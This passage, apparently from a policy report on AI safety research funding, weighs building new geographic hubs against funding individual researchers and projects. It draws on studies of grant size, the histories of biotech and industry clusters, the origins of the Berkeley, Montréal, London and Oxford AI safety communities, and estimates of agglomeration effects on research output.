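Supporters of new hubs raise most of the practical objections themselves. One is that starting a hub takes months of work by someone who can recruit people, raise money and run an office, and who could do other valuable work in that time. CalEA thinks a founder should spend about six months on each city before moving to the next, so its goal of four hubs in the first year needs at least two founders. CalEA calls finding them one of the plan's biggest bottlenecks. A commenter on the proposal replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing support programmes could advise more local organisers instead. That would be cheaper to try first. A government founding a research institute has a harder problem, because it needs a director whom other scientists respect, and most people who qualify already have important jobs.

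New hubs are also hard to start because an office's rent is hard to justify without researchers, and researchers have little reason to stay in a city without an office. Organisers can start with people who already live there, such as remote employees of distant organisations, and rent more space as the group grows. A government can hire a whole team at once. It could also ask researchers elsewhere to sign agreements to move only if, say, 30 others do. Nobody would then risk arriving alone, though 30 people might still be too few to sustain the hub.

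Cost is a stronger objection in some places than in others. Suppose a government has £2.1 million a year, and a researcher costs £100,000 in an established hub of 400 people and £70,000 in a new city. It can pay for 21 people in the established hub or 30 in the new city. If total output in a hub of L people is L^1.05, as in the earlier illustration, the 30 produce about 19 per cent more than the 21 would add to the established hub. But if the new city has to offer £100,000 to attract anyone, it also gets only 21 people, and they produce about 18 per cent less than they would add to the established hub. The saving depends on hiring people who already live in the new city and will accept local pay. The higher output also depends on their being as good as the researchers the established hub would hire and having someone to learn from, which a new hub may not be able to offer.

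Salaries are lower in poorer countries, but a hub there may need to spend more on infrastructure. Okolo and Raji put internet penetration at 37 per cent in Africa, compared with a world average of 67 per cent. An institute in a capital city may have a good connection but could still struggle to recruit people or collect data in places without one.

The hardest objection to answer is that new hubs pull people away from stronger ones. Supporters can reply that they mean to recruit people who would never have moved to the Bay Area or London, and a government could give preference to applicants from outside the field. But a hub of only newcomers has nobody to supervise them. If a senior researcher leaves London, where she supervises six people, to supervise six newcomers in Lisbon, the field gains six recruits, but six people in London need a new supervisor. It would do less harm if she visited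 Lisbon for a month at a time and supervised by video call in between, although she would have less time for each of the 12 people.

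## The case for funding people and projects instead of places

A government could also fund the best researchers and proposals and let the work happen wherever the applicants live. Officials would then not have to decide whether London needs more researchers or Lisbon should get its first few.

### Why officials choose places badly

Duranton sees a cluster as the result of many people's separate decisions about where to work. Officials cannot set its size directly, and its size is only weakly connected to local prosperity, which is their final goal. In AI safety, the final goal is useful research. A ministry that promises a hub of 200 people by 2030 could meet that target by hiring 200 people who produce little useful research. A grant for a particular piece of work would at least fund something closer to the goal.

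Officials also struggle to find out what is holding a hub back. Sharing, matching and learning all have the same visible effect: people in bigger clusters produce more. Suppose researchers in London publish more than equally experienced researchers in Manchester. The London researchers might benefit from a shared office, a wider choice of employers or conversations with colleagues, or London might simply have attracted better researchers. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a government can't tell from publication counts which one is right. Brakman and van Marrewijk (2012), in *Reflections on Cluster Policies*, conclude that officials would need so much information that cluster policies are bound to fail. They add that clusters are hard even to define, since anyone can draw a boundary around an uneven patch of activity and call it one. London, Oxford and Cambridge, for example,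 could be counted as one AI safety hub or three.

Funding people avoids some of this. A funder doesn't need to know why London is productive to judge whether a proposal for testing AI models is good. But it needs competent reviewers, and in a field of about 1,100 people, many of them will be colleagues, friends or rivals of the applicants.

Duranton's other objections are political. Organisations in a cluster know more about their own performance and prospects than the officials who fund them, and the officials know much more than voters. In the worst case, employers and a local authority use the policy to take public money for themselves. In milder cases, employers mislead officials and voters never notice. Voters can tell when their rubbish isn't collected, but they are unlikely to spot a cluster programme that achieves nothing. These gaps in knowledge are probably wider in AI safety, where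 few officials can judge a technical result and an institute may have to keep some of its tests confidential.

Politicians also prefer projects that people can see. Duranton expects them to favour an attempt to attract biotechnology firms over several small, useful schemes, however unlikely the attempt is to succeed. A minister can publicly open a national AI safety institute, which makes it more visible than 40 grants to researchers in a dozen towns. Organisations in a failing cluster may find it more rewarding to lobby for help than to improve their own work. A national programme also comes under pressure to give every region a share, which defeats the purpose if the benefits come from concentration.

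Politics affects grant programmes too, because ministers like to announce large funds. Funders also know less about the work than applicants do. But it is easier to stop funding a weak project than a weak institute. The project's grant ends after two or three years, while the institute has a lease to honour, and its staff and local member of parliament can defend it.

Being able to stop funding matters because activities move from place to place. Duranton cites Rochester in New York State, which became the centre of American photography after George Eastman transformed the industry there, and lost much of its prominence when photography went digital. AI safety methods may change faster than photography did. A funder can more easily give the next round of grants to different people than move a building.

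Duranton wants local governments to improve planning, transport and public services, and central governments to let places compete for employers. The place with the most to gain from a new employer should then bid the most for it. He does not recommend research grants, so his work supports funding people mainly by weakening the case for the alternatives. A ministry could combine funding people with competition between places by choosing the research teams itself and letting cities compete for them with cheap offices or housing.

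### Large grants or many small ones

A funder who ignores location still has to decide how large each grant should be. The evidence on grant size comes from older sciences, but it is relevant to AI safety centres because supporters of a strong centre often assume that a large sum does more in one organisation than divided among many.

In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether to concentrate money on a few scientists and groups. Most leaned towards spreading it out, though 28 were opinion pieces. Nineteen papers compared grant size with scientific performance, usually measured in publications or citations. In 17 of those, larger grants were associated with worse performance, made no detectable difference or brought diminishing gains above a certain level. The other two found that performance rose with funding but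 didn't check whether the gains diminished.

The funding level at which returns diminish varies too much for AI safety funders to borrow a figure from other fields. Among 2,938 grants from an American institute for basic medical science, output per laboratory rose only modestly once funding passed about $300,000 and fell once it passed about $750,000. Among 1,755 American mental health grants, returns started to diminish only above about $4.5 million. In South Africa, Fedderke and Goldschmidt compared holders of well-funded research chairs with similar scientists who had none, and estimated that each additional publication from a chair cost 22 times as much.

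Many of the studies are weak. Of the 24 that tested funding against performance, ten looked only for a simple correlation. The literature is also mostly North American, and nearly half of it covers medicine. More importantly for choosing a place, Aagaard and colleagues left out studies of concentration by university or region, and of the benefits of working near others. Their findings are therefore evidence against giving one team an enormous grant, but not against giving ten moderate grants to ten teams in the same city.

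Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who held grants from Canada's science and engineering council. For each person they compared four years of funding with publications, citations, the most cited paper and the number of very highly cited papers, using the model:

I = aF^b

Here I is scientific impact, F is funding, a is a constant and b measures how quickly impact rises with funding. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact, so dividing the money makes no difference to the total impact. If b is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so several small grants achieve more than one large grant.

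Fortin and Currie modelled a researcher's output as proportional to funding raised to the power b. For publications, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.39 in ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. At 0.40, a researcher with twice the money publishes about 32 per cent more papers, whereas a second, equally good researcher on the original grant would add 100 per cent. For citations, the estimates were 0.76, 0.73 and 1.14, but Fortin and Currie could not statistically rule out a value of 1 in any of the three fields, so citations may rise in proportion to funding. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers.

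They then looked at researchers whose grants had grown and found that their impact did not grow on average. Researchers who did well in the first four years tended to do well in the next four, whatever happened to their funding. Part of the link between money and output is therefore probably selection bias, which would make the true return on extra money even lower.

AI safety needs larger grants as well as small ones. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, and went to people who already had university posts. Twenty thousand pounds can do a lot for someone with a salary and an office. But many AI safety researchers work outside universities, and an engineer who wants to join them needs a grant large enough to live on.

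Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016) examined much larger sums in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a study of 57 centres of excellence that the Danish National Research Foundation established between 1993 and 2007, most of which it funded for ten years. The centres' papers received about twice the average number of citations for their fields. In a statistical model, citations per paper rose with a centre's annual grant up to about €1.45 million, then fell. The share of a centre's papers among the most cited tenth did not depend on the size of its grant. Citation rates tended to fall over time in the largest centres and rise in the smaller half, perhaps because large centres are harder to coordinate.

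The peak is less informative than it looks. Bloch and colleagues had no comparison group, so the centres' leading scientists might have been cited just as often without the money. The averages are also sensitive to a few extremely successful years, more than half of which fell in the group of centres just below the peak. Finally, citations per paper don't measure results per euro, and a centre twice the size with slightly fewer citations per paper could still produce far more good research in total.

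Bloch and colleagues say that their findings contradict those of Fortin and Currie, but both could be right, because Fortin and Currie studied small grants to individuals and Bloch and colleagues studied large centres. We can't learn much from either study about an organisation the size of the UK AI Security Institute. The 20 Danish centres with staff records averaged 26 full-time equivalent scientists, a quarter of the institute's technical staff. The Danish study also left out computer science, the field most like AI safety, because the citation database covered it poorly.

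A Japanese study by Ida and Fukuzawa has a better design. It compared members of centres of excellence with a control group, before and after the centres received their grants. According to Bloch and colleagues, publications rose significantly in four of eight fields and citations in three, including information science. In mathematics and physics, the effect on citations was negative. So large grants to centres sometimes work, including in information science, which is closer to AI safety than most of the other fields.

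Research groups seem to need about five to eight members, and studies find no consistent gain beyond that. This may be the more useful finding for a ministry, because a programme that funded people wherever they worked could offer grants big enough for a small team, instead of supporting isolated individuals or putting everything into one centre.

### Whether concentration narrows a field

Concentrated funding may also reduce how many ideas researchers try. Aagaard (2019), in *Quality criteria and concentration of research funding*, says that the growing concentration of funding in many countries affects research diversity and the choice of topics. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish grants were heavily skewed towards a small elite of scientists and a select group of subjects.

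This is a serious worry in AI safety because nobody knows which approaches will work. Suppose a funder supports ten projects, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. At least one will succeed about 65 per cent of the time. One large project would need a 65 per cent chance of success to do as well. Fortin and Currie make a similar argument when they call each grant-holder an experiment. They calculated that the best paper from one well-funded researcher received, on average, 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers who each had half the money.

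The argument is weakest where it assumes that separate projects are independent. Ten projects that rely on the same mistaken assumption about how AI models work will fail together, even if they are in ten different cities. A funder who wants variety has to select for it, perhaps by reserving money for neglected approaches or by drawing lots among proposals that pass a basic review. Too much variety is also a problem. If the field's 1,100 people, including those who work on policy, were split equally among 200 topics, each topic would have five or six.

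Leading scientists can narrow a field even when they do not hold most of its funding, because newcomers depend on them for advice, references and jobs. Researchers have studied how much others depend on such scientists by looking at what happens after they die, since a sudden death is unlikely to be caused by the state of the field. According to work cited in *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, the collaborators of an eminent life scientist publish 5 to 8 per cent less after the death, but the field as a whole might not suffer. If newcomers did good work on questions the leader had discouraged, the leader had probably been keeping good ideas out, whereas if nobody replaced the lost work, the leader had mostly been helping.

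AI safety has fewer senior researchers than the life sciences, so each one's opinion of a research direction may carry more weight with funders and employers. But they also do most of the supervising, so losing one could leave several newcomers without a teacher, which would be a larger loss than a 5 to 8 per cent drop among established collaborators. The field also lacks its own peer-reviewed conference, which gives its leaders one less way to exclude outsiders. A funder worried about senior researchers' influence could send proposals to reviewers from neighbouring subjects and still pay the senior researchers to supervise.

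### What small grants cannot buy

Some research needs more money than any small grant provides. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists supercomputers, large telescopes and comprehensive databases among the expensive resources that often advance science. Fifty AI safety grants of £20,000 total £1 million, but none of the 50 researchers could run a £500,000 experiment. This is a good argument for buying computing time in bulk, but a weaker one for funding a large research centre, because researchers can also use the machines remotely.

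Access to unreleased AI models is harder to divide. A company that lets outsiders test a model before its release has to trust them with commercial secrets and check that they can keep the model secure. It may be willing to do this with one public institute, but probably not with 50 grant-holders who work from home. The institute also needs vetted staff, secure systems and lawyers, and some of those costs are much the same for five testers as for 50. Grant-holders could visit the institute to run their tests, as astronomers visit an observatory, if the company agreed. But somebody would still have to fund the institute and decide where to put it.

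An experienced engineer who won't move to Berkeley is also unlikely to leave a permanent post for a two-year grant. A government could offer seven-year fellowships, but fellows still need an organisation to employ them, handle their visas and give them colleagues. Universities can do this in many cities, so a national programme could attach long-term posts to whichever university a good applicant prefers. This would not help someone whose local university has no interest in the subject.

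Small grants also take more work to award. Funding 50 teams means signing 50 contracts and reviewing many more applications, which is a burden for a ministry with only a few people who understand AI safety. Large groups create administrative work too, but it falls on the researchers. Aagaard and colleagues cite an old complaint that the heads of big teams become managers who spend nearly all their time on fundraising and organisation instead of research and students.

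### Where open competitions send the money

Like competitions for centre grants, open competitions for people and projects may send most of the money to established places, because reviewers tend to reward past success. Aagaard and colleagues cite an analysis of US National Institutes of Health grants from 1985 to 2015, which found that a small group of investigators and institutes received a growing share of the money, and a Japanese study by Shibayama, which found that research grants were distributed more unequally among institutions than publications were.

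This can happen without anyone intending it. Madsen and Aagaard attribute the Danish pattern to funders that have overlapping priorities, judge applicants mainly on excellence and don't coordinate. If five funders each choose the ten best applicants by the same criteria, the same ten people could win five grants each. Something similar could easily happen in AI safety, where a strong applicant may approach a government, a charity and a company in the same year. Applicants in London can also ask last year's winners to read their proposals, which is harder for someone working alone in another city.

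Whether this is a problem depends on what the government wants. If it only wants good research, it can accept that most of the money goes to London, because strong applicants elsewhere still have a chance. If it wants expertise in a particular region, or a second hub, an open competition is unlikely to produce either. Limiting how much one person or organisation can receive, or reserving a share for first-time applicants, would spread the money more widely. But neither would bring researchers together in a new city, and reserving a share for one region would mean officials were choosing places again.

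## How research hubs form, and how those of AI safety did

A ministry that wants a hub in a new city needs to know how existing hubs began. Sociologists and economists have traced the origins of several, mostly in biology, biotechnology and manufacturing. Few of the people involved set out to create a hub, and in several cases the decisive event was a quarrel or a takeover.

### From a loose network to a discipline

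In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Mullins (1972) divided the history of the phage group into four stages. The group's biologists helped create molecular biology by studying phages, viruses that infect bacteria. At first, a few people share an approach to a problem but have little contact. They then form a network by writing to each other, visiting and recruiting. Next, they gather at a few institutions and train students there. Finally, the students take jobs elsewhere, and the subject becomes an ordinary specialty with its own posts and journals.

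The group formed around Max Delbrück, a former physicist who thought phages were ideal for studying the gene. Many later leaders of molecular biology were students or postdoctoral fellows in his group at the California Institute of Technology, according to Edgar and Wood in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life*. In 1945 he organised a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, credits the course with shaping the field. *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, a popular history of science, claims that almost every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology leads back to Delbrück or his colleagues Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey.

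A summer course is much cheaper than an institute, and Cold Spring Harbor didn't have to employ the people it taught. AI safety has similar short training programmes. But many of the biologists had a laboratory to go back to, where they could use what they had learned, whereas someone who finishes an AI safety course may have no similar place to go.

The last stage matters for how a government judges a hub. In this kind of account, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, a successful group disperses because its students do well and one institution can no longer hold them all. An official who counted only the staff at Caltech would have recorded those departures as losses. The glossary adds that most such groups fail, and that success depends on a coherent research programme. The phage group is a famous success, so its history doesn't show how many similar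 groups failed despite having a gifted founder and a good summer course.

### Scarce knowledge and where it was

Biotechnology allows a better test, because economists could compare places where companies appeared with places where they didn't. *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (Zucker, Darby and Brewer, working paper 1994, journal article 1998) divided the United States into 183 economic areas and counted the biotechnology enterprises founded in each between 1976 and 1989. It also identified 337 "star" scientists worldwide who had reported unusually many genetic sequences. A later NBER summary, *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, counts 327 stars and puts the threshold at more than 40 discoveries or at least 20 articles by 1990.

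The statistical model has roughly this form:

log λ = a + b₁S + b₂C + b₃U + b₄V

Here λ is the expected number of new enterprises in an area, S is the number of active stars, C is the number of active scientists who had written papers with a star, U stands for measures of the local universities, and V is the number of venture capital firms. Because the left side is a logarithm, each extra star changes λ by a percentage. If, for example, b₁ were 0.1, one more star would be associated with about 10.5 per cent more expected enterprises.

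Zucker and colleagues found that star scientists predicted where and when biotechnology enterprises appeared, even after allowing for the quality of local universities. Each additional venture capital firm was associated with about 1.4 per cent more enterprises when the model left out the scientists, but the relationship turned negative once they were included. The economists had no settled explanation for the negative sign, but the change suggests that venture capital had seemed to matter because investors were in the same places as the scientists.

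Stars mattered because a scientist could learn the new genetic methods only by working beside someone who already used them. *Virtuous Circles of Productivity* reports that stars protected their ideas in the early years and tended to collaborate within their own institutions, which kept the knowledge local. The knowledge became less scarce over time, and Zucker and Darby (1996), in *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, put its period of extraordinary value at some 10 to 15 years after the founding discovery of 1973. By the end of the 1980s, discovering a gene sequence was no longer enough for a doctorate at a major university, and after 1985 the link between stars and new enterprises virtually disappeared. A region that began recruiting stars in 1988 would have been too late to get much from them.

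In the early years, areas with more of the stars' co-authors had fewer new enterprises, other things being equal. Zucker and colleagues suggest that teaching these co-authors took time the stars could have spent founding companies. This explanation is a guess, and the estimate was unstable, but AI safety's few senior researchers face the same choice between supervising newcomers and starting organisations.

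The findings apply only partly to AI safety. AI safety researchers publish most of their methods, often with code, so a student in Lisbon can learn them without moving. It is probably hard to learn from a distance how to train the largest models, because companies keep that experience secret, and how to judge which experiments are worth running. Biotechnology's star scientists could also become rich by founding a company, whereas most AI safety organisations are non-profits or public bodies. And some stars may have chosen regions that would have attracted companies anyway.

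### People who leave and stay nearby

A spin-off is an organisation founded by people who leave an existing one, usually in the same area. The economist Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, thought spin-offs were the main reason carmakers gathered in Detroit and chipmakers in Silicon Valley. None of the first 69 American car producers, all started by 1900, was in the Detroit area. Olds Motor Works began producing cars there in 1901, and another 109 firms followed by 1924. Detroit's share of American car output reached 65 per cent in 1910 and more than 80 per cent in 1925. Chipmakers were at first mostly in New York, Boston and Los Angeles. Fairchild Semiconductor opened in Silicon Valley in 1957, and over 120 firms followed by 1986.

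Employees of good firms learn things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as how to organise production. Some of them leave to start their own firms, and better firms tend to produce better spinoffs. The new firms usually locate nearby, so good firms accumulate around the first one. Much of the rest is chance, because nobody could have known in 1900 that several of the best early carmakers would be in Detroit.

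Klepper's explanation is a problem for the case for strengthening hubs. If he is right, firms in Detroit did well largely because their founders had worked at good firms, and they might have done as well in Cleveland. A cluster could then be large and excellent even if its members gained little from being near each other. Subsidising more firms to move there would be a waste, but paying a good organisation to train people who later left would not.

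*Scaling Production*, a later business history paper, questions this account. It re-examines Detroit because of two anomalies, and notes that the earlier analysis relied mainly on how long firms survived. Survival is an imperfect measure of what made Detroit the centre of the industry, since a firm can last for decades and make few cars. Detroit certainly had spin-offs, but it is less clear how much of its growth they explain.

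The garment industry of Bangladesh is closer to what a ministry might attempt, because its founders brought in the scarce knowledge from abroad. The country had almost no garment industry before 1978, when the South Korean firm Daewoo agreed to help a new company, Desh Garments. Desh sent 126 workers to South Korea for six months of training. By 1988, 664 firms had entered the industry. Desh was in Chittagong, but most of the others opened in Dhaka. A government that paid for a similar scheme in AI safety could found a national field but see it grow in a different city from the one it chose.

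San Diego's biotechnology cluster shows how people leaving one company can create new firms and also make it less risky to work for them. Ivor Royston and Howard Birndorf, two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, founded the cluster's first company, Hybritech, in 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly bought it in 1986, for $400 million according to Voice of San Diego's *How San Diego Biotech Started and Where It's Going* (2008). Many of Hybritech's early employees disliked Lilly's conservative corporate culture and left to start or help other companies. Casper (2007), in *How do technology clusters emerge and become sustainable*, studied how managers moved between San Diego's companies and found that the former Hybritech managers formed the core of a wider network. A manager who knows people at many local companies can risk joining a new one, because she is likely to find another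 job if it fails.

Estimates of how many companies grew out of Hybritech vary. Pharmaceutical Executive cites a newspaper's count of more than 50 offspring in 2003, while Voice of San Diego reports a trade body's estimate of about 150 companies with roots in Hybritech, nearly a quarter of the local total. The higher figure probably includes the offspring of offspring.

San Diego's early public money went to science. The city gave 27 acres of oceanfront land to the Salk Institute, and the state opened a research university. UC San Diego's *Biotechnology Cluster Project San Diego Analysis* says the research institutions recruited world-class scientists from the beginning. The university hired Royston and Birndorf from Stanford, but the founding of Hybritech and its managers' falling-out with Lilly were not part of any government plan.

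### Places that had the resources and no cluster

The sociologist Walter Powell objected that most studies start with a famous cluster and work backwards. In a summary for NovaUCD's *Building Robust Business Clusters*, he describes studying instead eleven American regions that had comparable resources when biotechnology began. In a 2012 chapter, Powell, Kelley Packalen and Kjersten Whittington reported that only three, the Bay Area, Boston and San Diego, developed large and well-connected clusters.

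Their explanation concerns how organisations dealt with each other. The successful regions had several kinds of organisation and an anchor institution, whose people, money or facilities drew others to the place. The anchor connected other organisations without controlling them. People also carried habits from one kind of work to another, as when professors founded companies and went on publishing. In northern New Jersey, by contrast, large drug companies had plenty of money and scientists but dominated the area. New Jersey also had Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, but the chip industry grew up in California. Frederick Terman of Stanford later tried to build a rival to Silicon Valley in New Jersey and failed.

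The three winners didn't all succeed in the same way either. *Accounting for Emergence and Novelty in Boston and Bay Area Biotechnology* uses data on alliances between organisations from 1988 to 1999 and finds that the two regions developed very differently. Universities and hospitals held Boston's early network together, while venture capitalists played a larger role in the Bay Area. With only eleven regions and many possible causes, nobody can be sure which differences mattered. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a strong university and a large budget are not enough.

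The histories suggest a rough sequence. A few people have scarce knowledge, and an anchor institution gives them a base. Some of its staff leave and found organisations nearby. Eventually the network as a whole attracts newcomers, even those with no particular employer in mind. The evidence is strongest for the importance of the founders, because Zucker and colleagues compared 183 areas. It is weaker for the later steps, because it comes mostly from places that succeeded.

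### A field that began online

AI safety departs from the sequence at the start, because much of its network formed online. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities merged into one, with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. These communities were interested in effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources), the very long-term future, and risks to human survival. The study examines four things that hold the merged community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

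None of these requires people to live in the same city. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps up with safety research in her spare time. In Mullins's terms, the field had a network before it had much of a cluster, and people could join it from almost anywhere.

Ahmed and colleagues note that the community also survived the loss of a major donor. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave it large sums in 2022 and dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt later that year. But they criticise how far the community's moral convictions shape its claims about AI, and a new hub that recruited from the same forums would probably hire people who share those convictions. The study is about culture, so it doesn't show how much the hubs contributed to the field's research. Some AI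 safety researchers would also object to being counted as members of one community.

### Berkeley

Several of the organisations that made the Bay Area a hub began elsewhere. MIRI started in Georgia as the Singularity Institute and moved west. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, moved from New York to San Francisco. It helped to create Open Philanthropy, which was the field's largest private funder for many years. People in the effective altruism community have suggested that MIRI and GiveWell moved to be near their donors.

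If so, money attracted organisations to Berkeley, whereas the biotechnology study found that local investors mattered little. The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a biotechnology company could hope to earn a profit, which gave investors a reason to seek it out. A small charity with an unusual idea in 2005 had very few possible donors and good reason to be near them. The suggestion that money drew organisations to Berkeley rests on people's recollections, though. The Bay Area might have become the main hub even if MIRI had stayed in Georgia, because it already had some of the world's leading AI companies and two strong computer science departments.

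The spin-offs are easier to document. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015. In 2021 a group of its former staff founded Anthropic in the same city, after disagreements about the company's direction. Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley that year, and its team for testing AI models became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. This closely resembles what happened in Detroit and San Diego, including the disagreements. California law helps because the state's courts won't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. Governments elsewhere could change their laws on such contracts at almost no cost.

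Government money played little direct part in this. Federal grants had supported computer science at Berkeley and Stanford for decades, but private donors and investors paid for the AI safety organisations.

Berkeley's growth may also have weakened communities elsewhere. Some members of the rationalist community say that New York and Melbourne had enough people for their own hubs until Berkeley organisations repeatedly recruited the most active ones. Others think the community never had enough people or commitment to sustain several hubs. Nobody counted, so it's hard to say who is right. University groups seem to cope better with departures because everyone expects students to leave, and new ones arrive each autumn, though a group can still collapse when a talented organiser graduates.

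### Montréal

Government money came earliest in Montréal. Yoshua Bengio joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, when most computer scientists had little interest in them. From 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with public funding, supported a small programme that brought him together with others working on neural networks, much as the phage course had brought biologists together. The programme paid for meetings and modest research support.

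When neural networks began to outperform other methods in about 2012, Montréal had people whom companies badly wanted to hire. Google and Facebook opened laboratories there in 2016 and 2017. In 2017 the federal government announced a national AI strategy and divided its C$125 million among Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, and institutes in Toronto and Edmonton. Public funding was therefore small before a hub was visible and became much larger after companies had started to arrive.

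Canada funded all this for machine learning in general, but in doing so it unintentionally paid for the foundations of an AI safety hub. Bengio turned much of his attention to the dangers of advanced AI only in 2023, and LawZero followed two years later with staff from the community he had built.

BetaKit reports that LawZero is a non-profit so that markets and governments can't put pressure on it. However, it now has a large grant from Canada and Germany. Montréal also depends heavily on Bengio. Hybritech's influence lasted because dozens of its managers went on to lead other companies, and Montréal doesn't yet have a comparable group running AI safety organisations.

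### London before and after 2023

London's hub formed around a company, DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded there in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London, in a neuroscience unit funded by a private foundation. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but kept it in London, where the company built up an AI safety team. For years, though, DeepMind was the only large employer in the field in London, and there were few other organisations. People who left its safety team could go to Oxford or California, or leave the field.

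That changed quickly in 2023. The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April and turned it into the institute in November. OpenAI chose London for its first office outside the United States. The London Initiative for Safe AI also opened, as did Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests whether AI models deceive people.

Government money came to London late, thirteen years after DeepMind was founded. Some of what followed had other causes. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and made AI safety a much larger subject everywhere, and Apollo was already being planned when ministers announced the taskforce. The institute probably made London more attractive, since researchers could now change employers without leaving the city, but the dates alone can't show how large its effect was.

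So far, the most visible movement of people has been into the institute. The clusters in Detroit and San Diego grew because people left their employers to found companies, which suggests that the next stage depends on people leaving the institute. A civil servant who leaves to found a testing company in London would be doing the same, though the department that trained her may see her departure as a failure to retain staff.

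### Oxford and the end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford had the oldest academic centre of the four, the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the university in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity. Private donors paid for most of its work. The institute was a good example of an anchor, because people came to Oxford to work there and some stayed to build other organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism developed nearby, and the institute's programme on AI governance left the university in 2021 to become a non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

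The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement describes growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that the remaining staff's contracts would not be renewed. Some press reports linked the closure to controversies about Bostrom and effective altruism, but most of those date from late 2022 and 2023, so they can't explain a freeze that began in 2020.

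The faculty has never given an equally detailed account, but it may have had good reasons. A philosophy department with a few dozen permanent posts could reasonably worry about a fast-growing institute whose staff mostly weren't philosophers and whose funding came from a handful of donors. The department would have been responsible for the staff's contracts if the money had run out.

The closure shows that money and reputation don't protect a centre that can't hire without its host's permission. Donors were still interested in the subject, and a larger grant would not have lifted the freeze. The governance researchers avoided the closure because they had already left. Oxford remained a hub after losing its best-known centre because other researchers were still working in and around the university. If all the city's researchers in the field had worked for the institute, the same decision would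 have ended the hub.

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A university can sponsor visas and award doctorates that other employers recognise. Research units inside government departments are also vulnerable, because a new minister can cut their budgets or change their purpose.

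A government that funds a centre at a university could use the grant agreement to require the university to let the director fill funded posts without case-by-case approval, to give two years' notice before closing the centre, and to allow the grant and the staff to move to another host. Universities might resist the last condition, but it is the one that would have helped most in Oxford.

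## How much working near others raises research output

Economists have measured agglomeration benefits since the 1970s, mostly by comparing output per worker or wages between places where an industry is large and places where it is small. In 1973 Shefer estimated that an industry could become up to 25 per cent more productive when its local employment doubled. Two years later Sveikauskas used a more robust method and got 6 to 7 per cent. According to Duranton, research over the next 20 years mostly supported Sveikauskas's estimate.

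The usual measure is an elasticity, the percentage change in output per person associated with a one per cent change in the size of a cluster. Duranton uses elasticities from a survey by Rosenthal and Strange (2004), which range from 0.02 to 0.10, with a midpoint of 0.04 or 0.05. He estimates that doubling an activity's concentration in a typical area is associated with about 4 per cent more output per worker. Even in an industry with a high elasticity of 0.08, the cluster has to more than treble before each worker produces 10 per cent more.

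AI safety hubs differ in size by much more than a factor of two, so small elasticities can still matter. A researcher in a hub of 500 would produce about 5 per cent more than one in a hub of 50 at an elasticity of 0.02, 12 per cent more at 0.05 and 26 per cent more at 0.10.

Even these figures probably overstate what clustering does. Many studies estimate the effect of one industry growing while the others stay the same size. But then the whole city grows too, and people in bigger cities tend to be more productive whatever their industry. Causation can also run backwards. California may have more winemakers than upstate New York simply because it is a better place to make wine. Duranton thinks this second bias is mild.

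The larger problem is skill, because the best people in an industry often work in its biggest cluster. Combes and colleagues followed French workers over time, so they could account for differences in skill that a survey would miss. Accounting for skill reduced the average elasticity of wages from 0.043 to 0.021. At the lower figure, a researcher in the hub of 500 would produce about 5 per cent more than one in the hub of 50, instead of about 10 per cent. AI safety probably needs a correction at least as large, because ambitious people from many countries compete for jobs at a few employers in San Francisco and London.

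There is less evidence on innovation, and it is less favourable to clusters. Duranton cites Feldman and Audretsch, who found that a varied local economy encouraged innovation, while specialisation in one activity considerably reduced it. If that is true of AI safety, a small group in a city with good machine learning, computer security and statistics departments may be at less of a disadvantage than its size suggests.

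### Inventors in large clusters

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, came closer to measuring research by following 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest computer science clusters had 69 per cent of the country's inventors in that field, and the ten largest semiconductor clusters had 77 per cent. After allowing for differences between cities, fields, employers and individual inventors, Moretti found that an inventor in a cluster twice as large filed about 5 per cent more patents (an elasticity of 0.0676). Two further tests persuaded him that the clusters caused the difference.

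*Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, a later economics paper, cites Moretti's study for the claim that large clusters make inventors more productive. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, used the study to inform its housing grants and hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend it. Wiebe found more and more problems with the study as he examined it.

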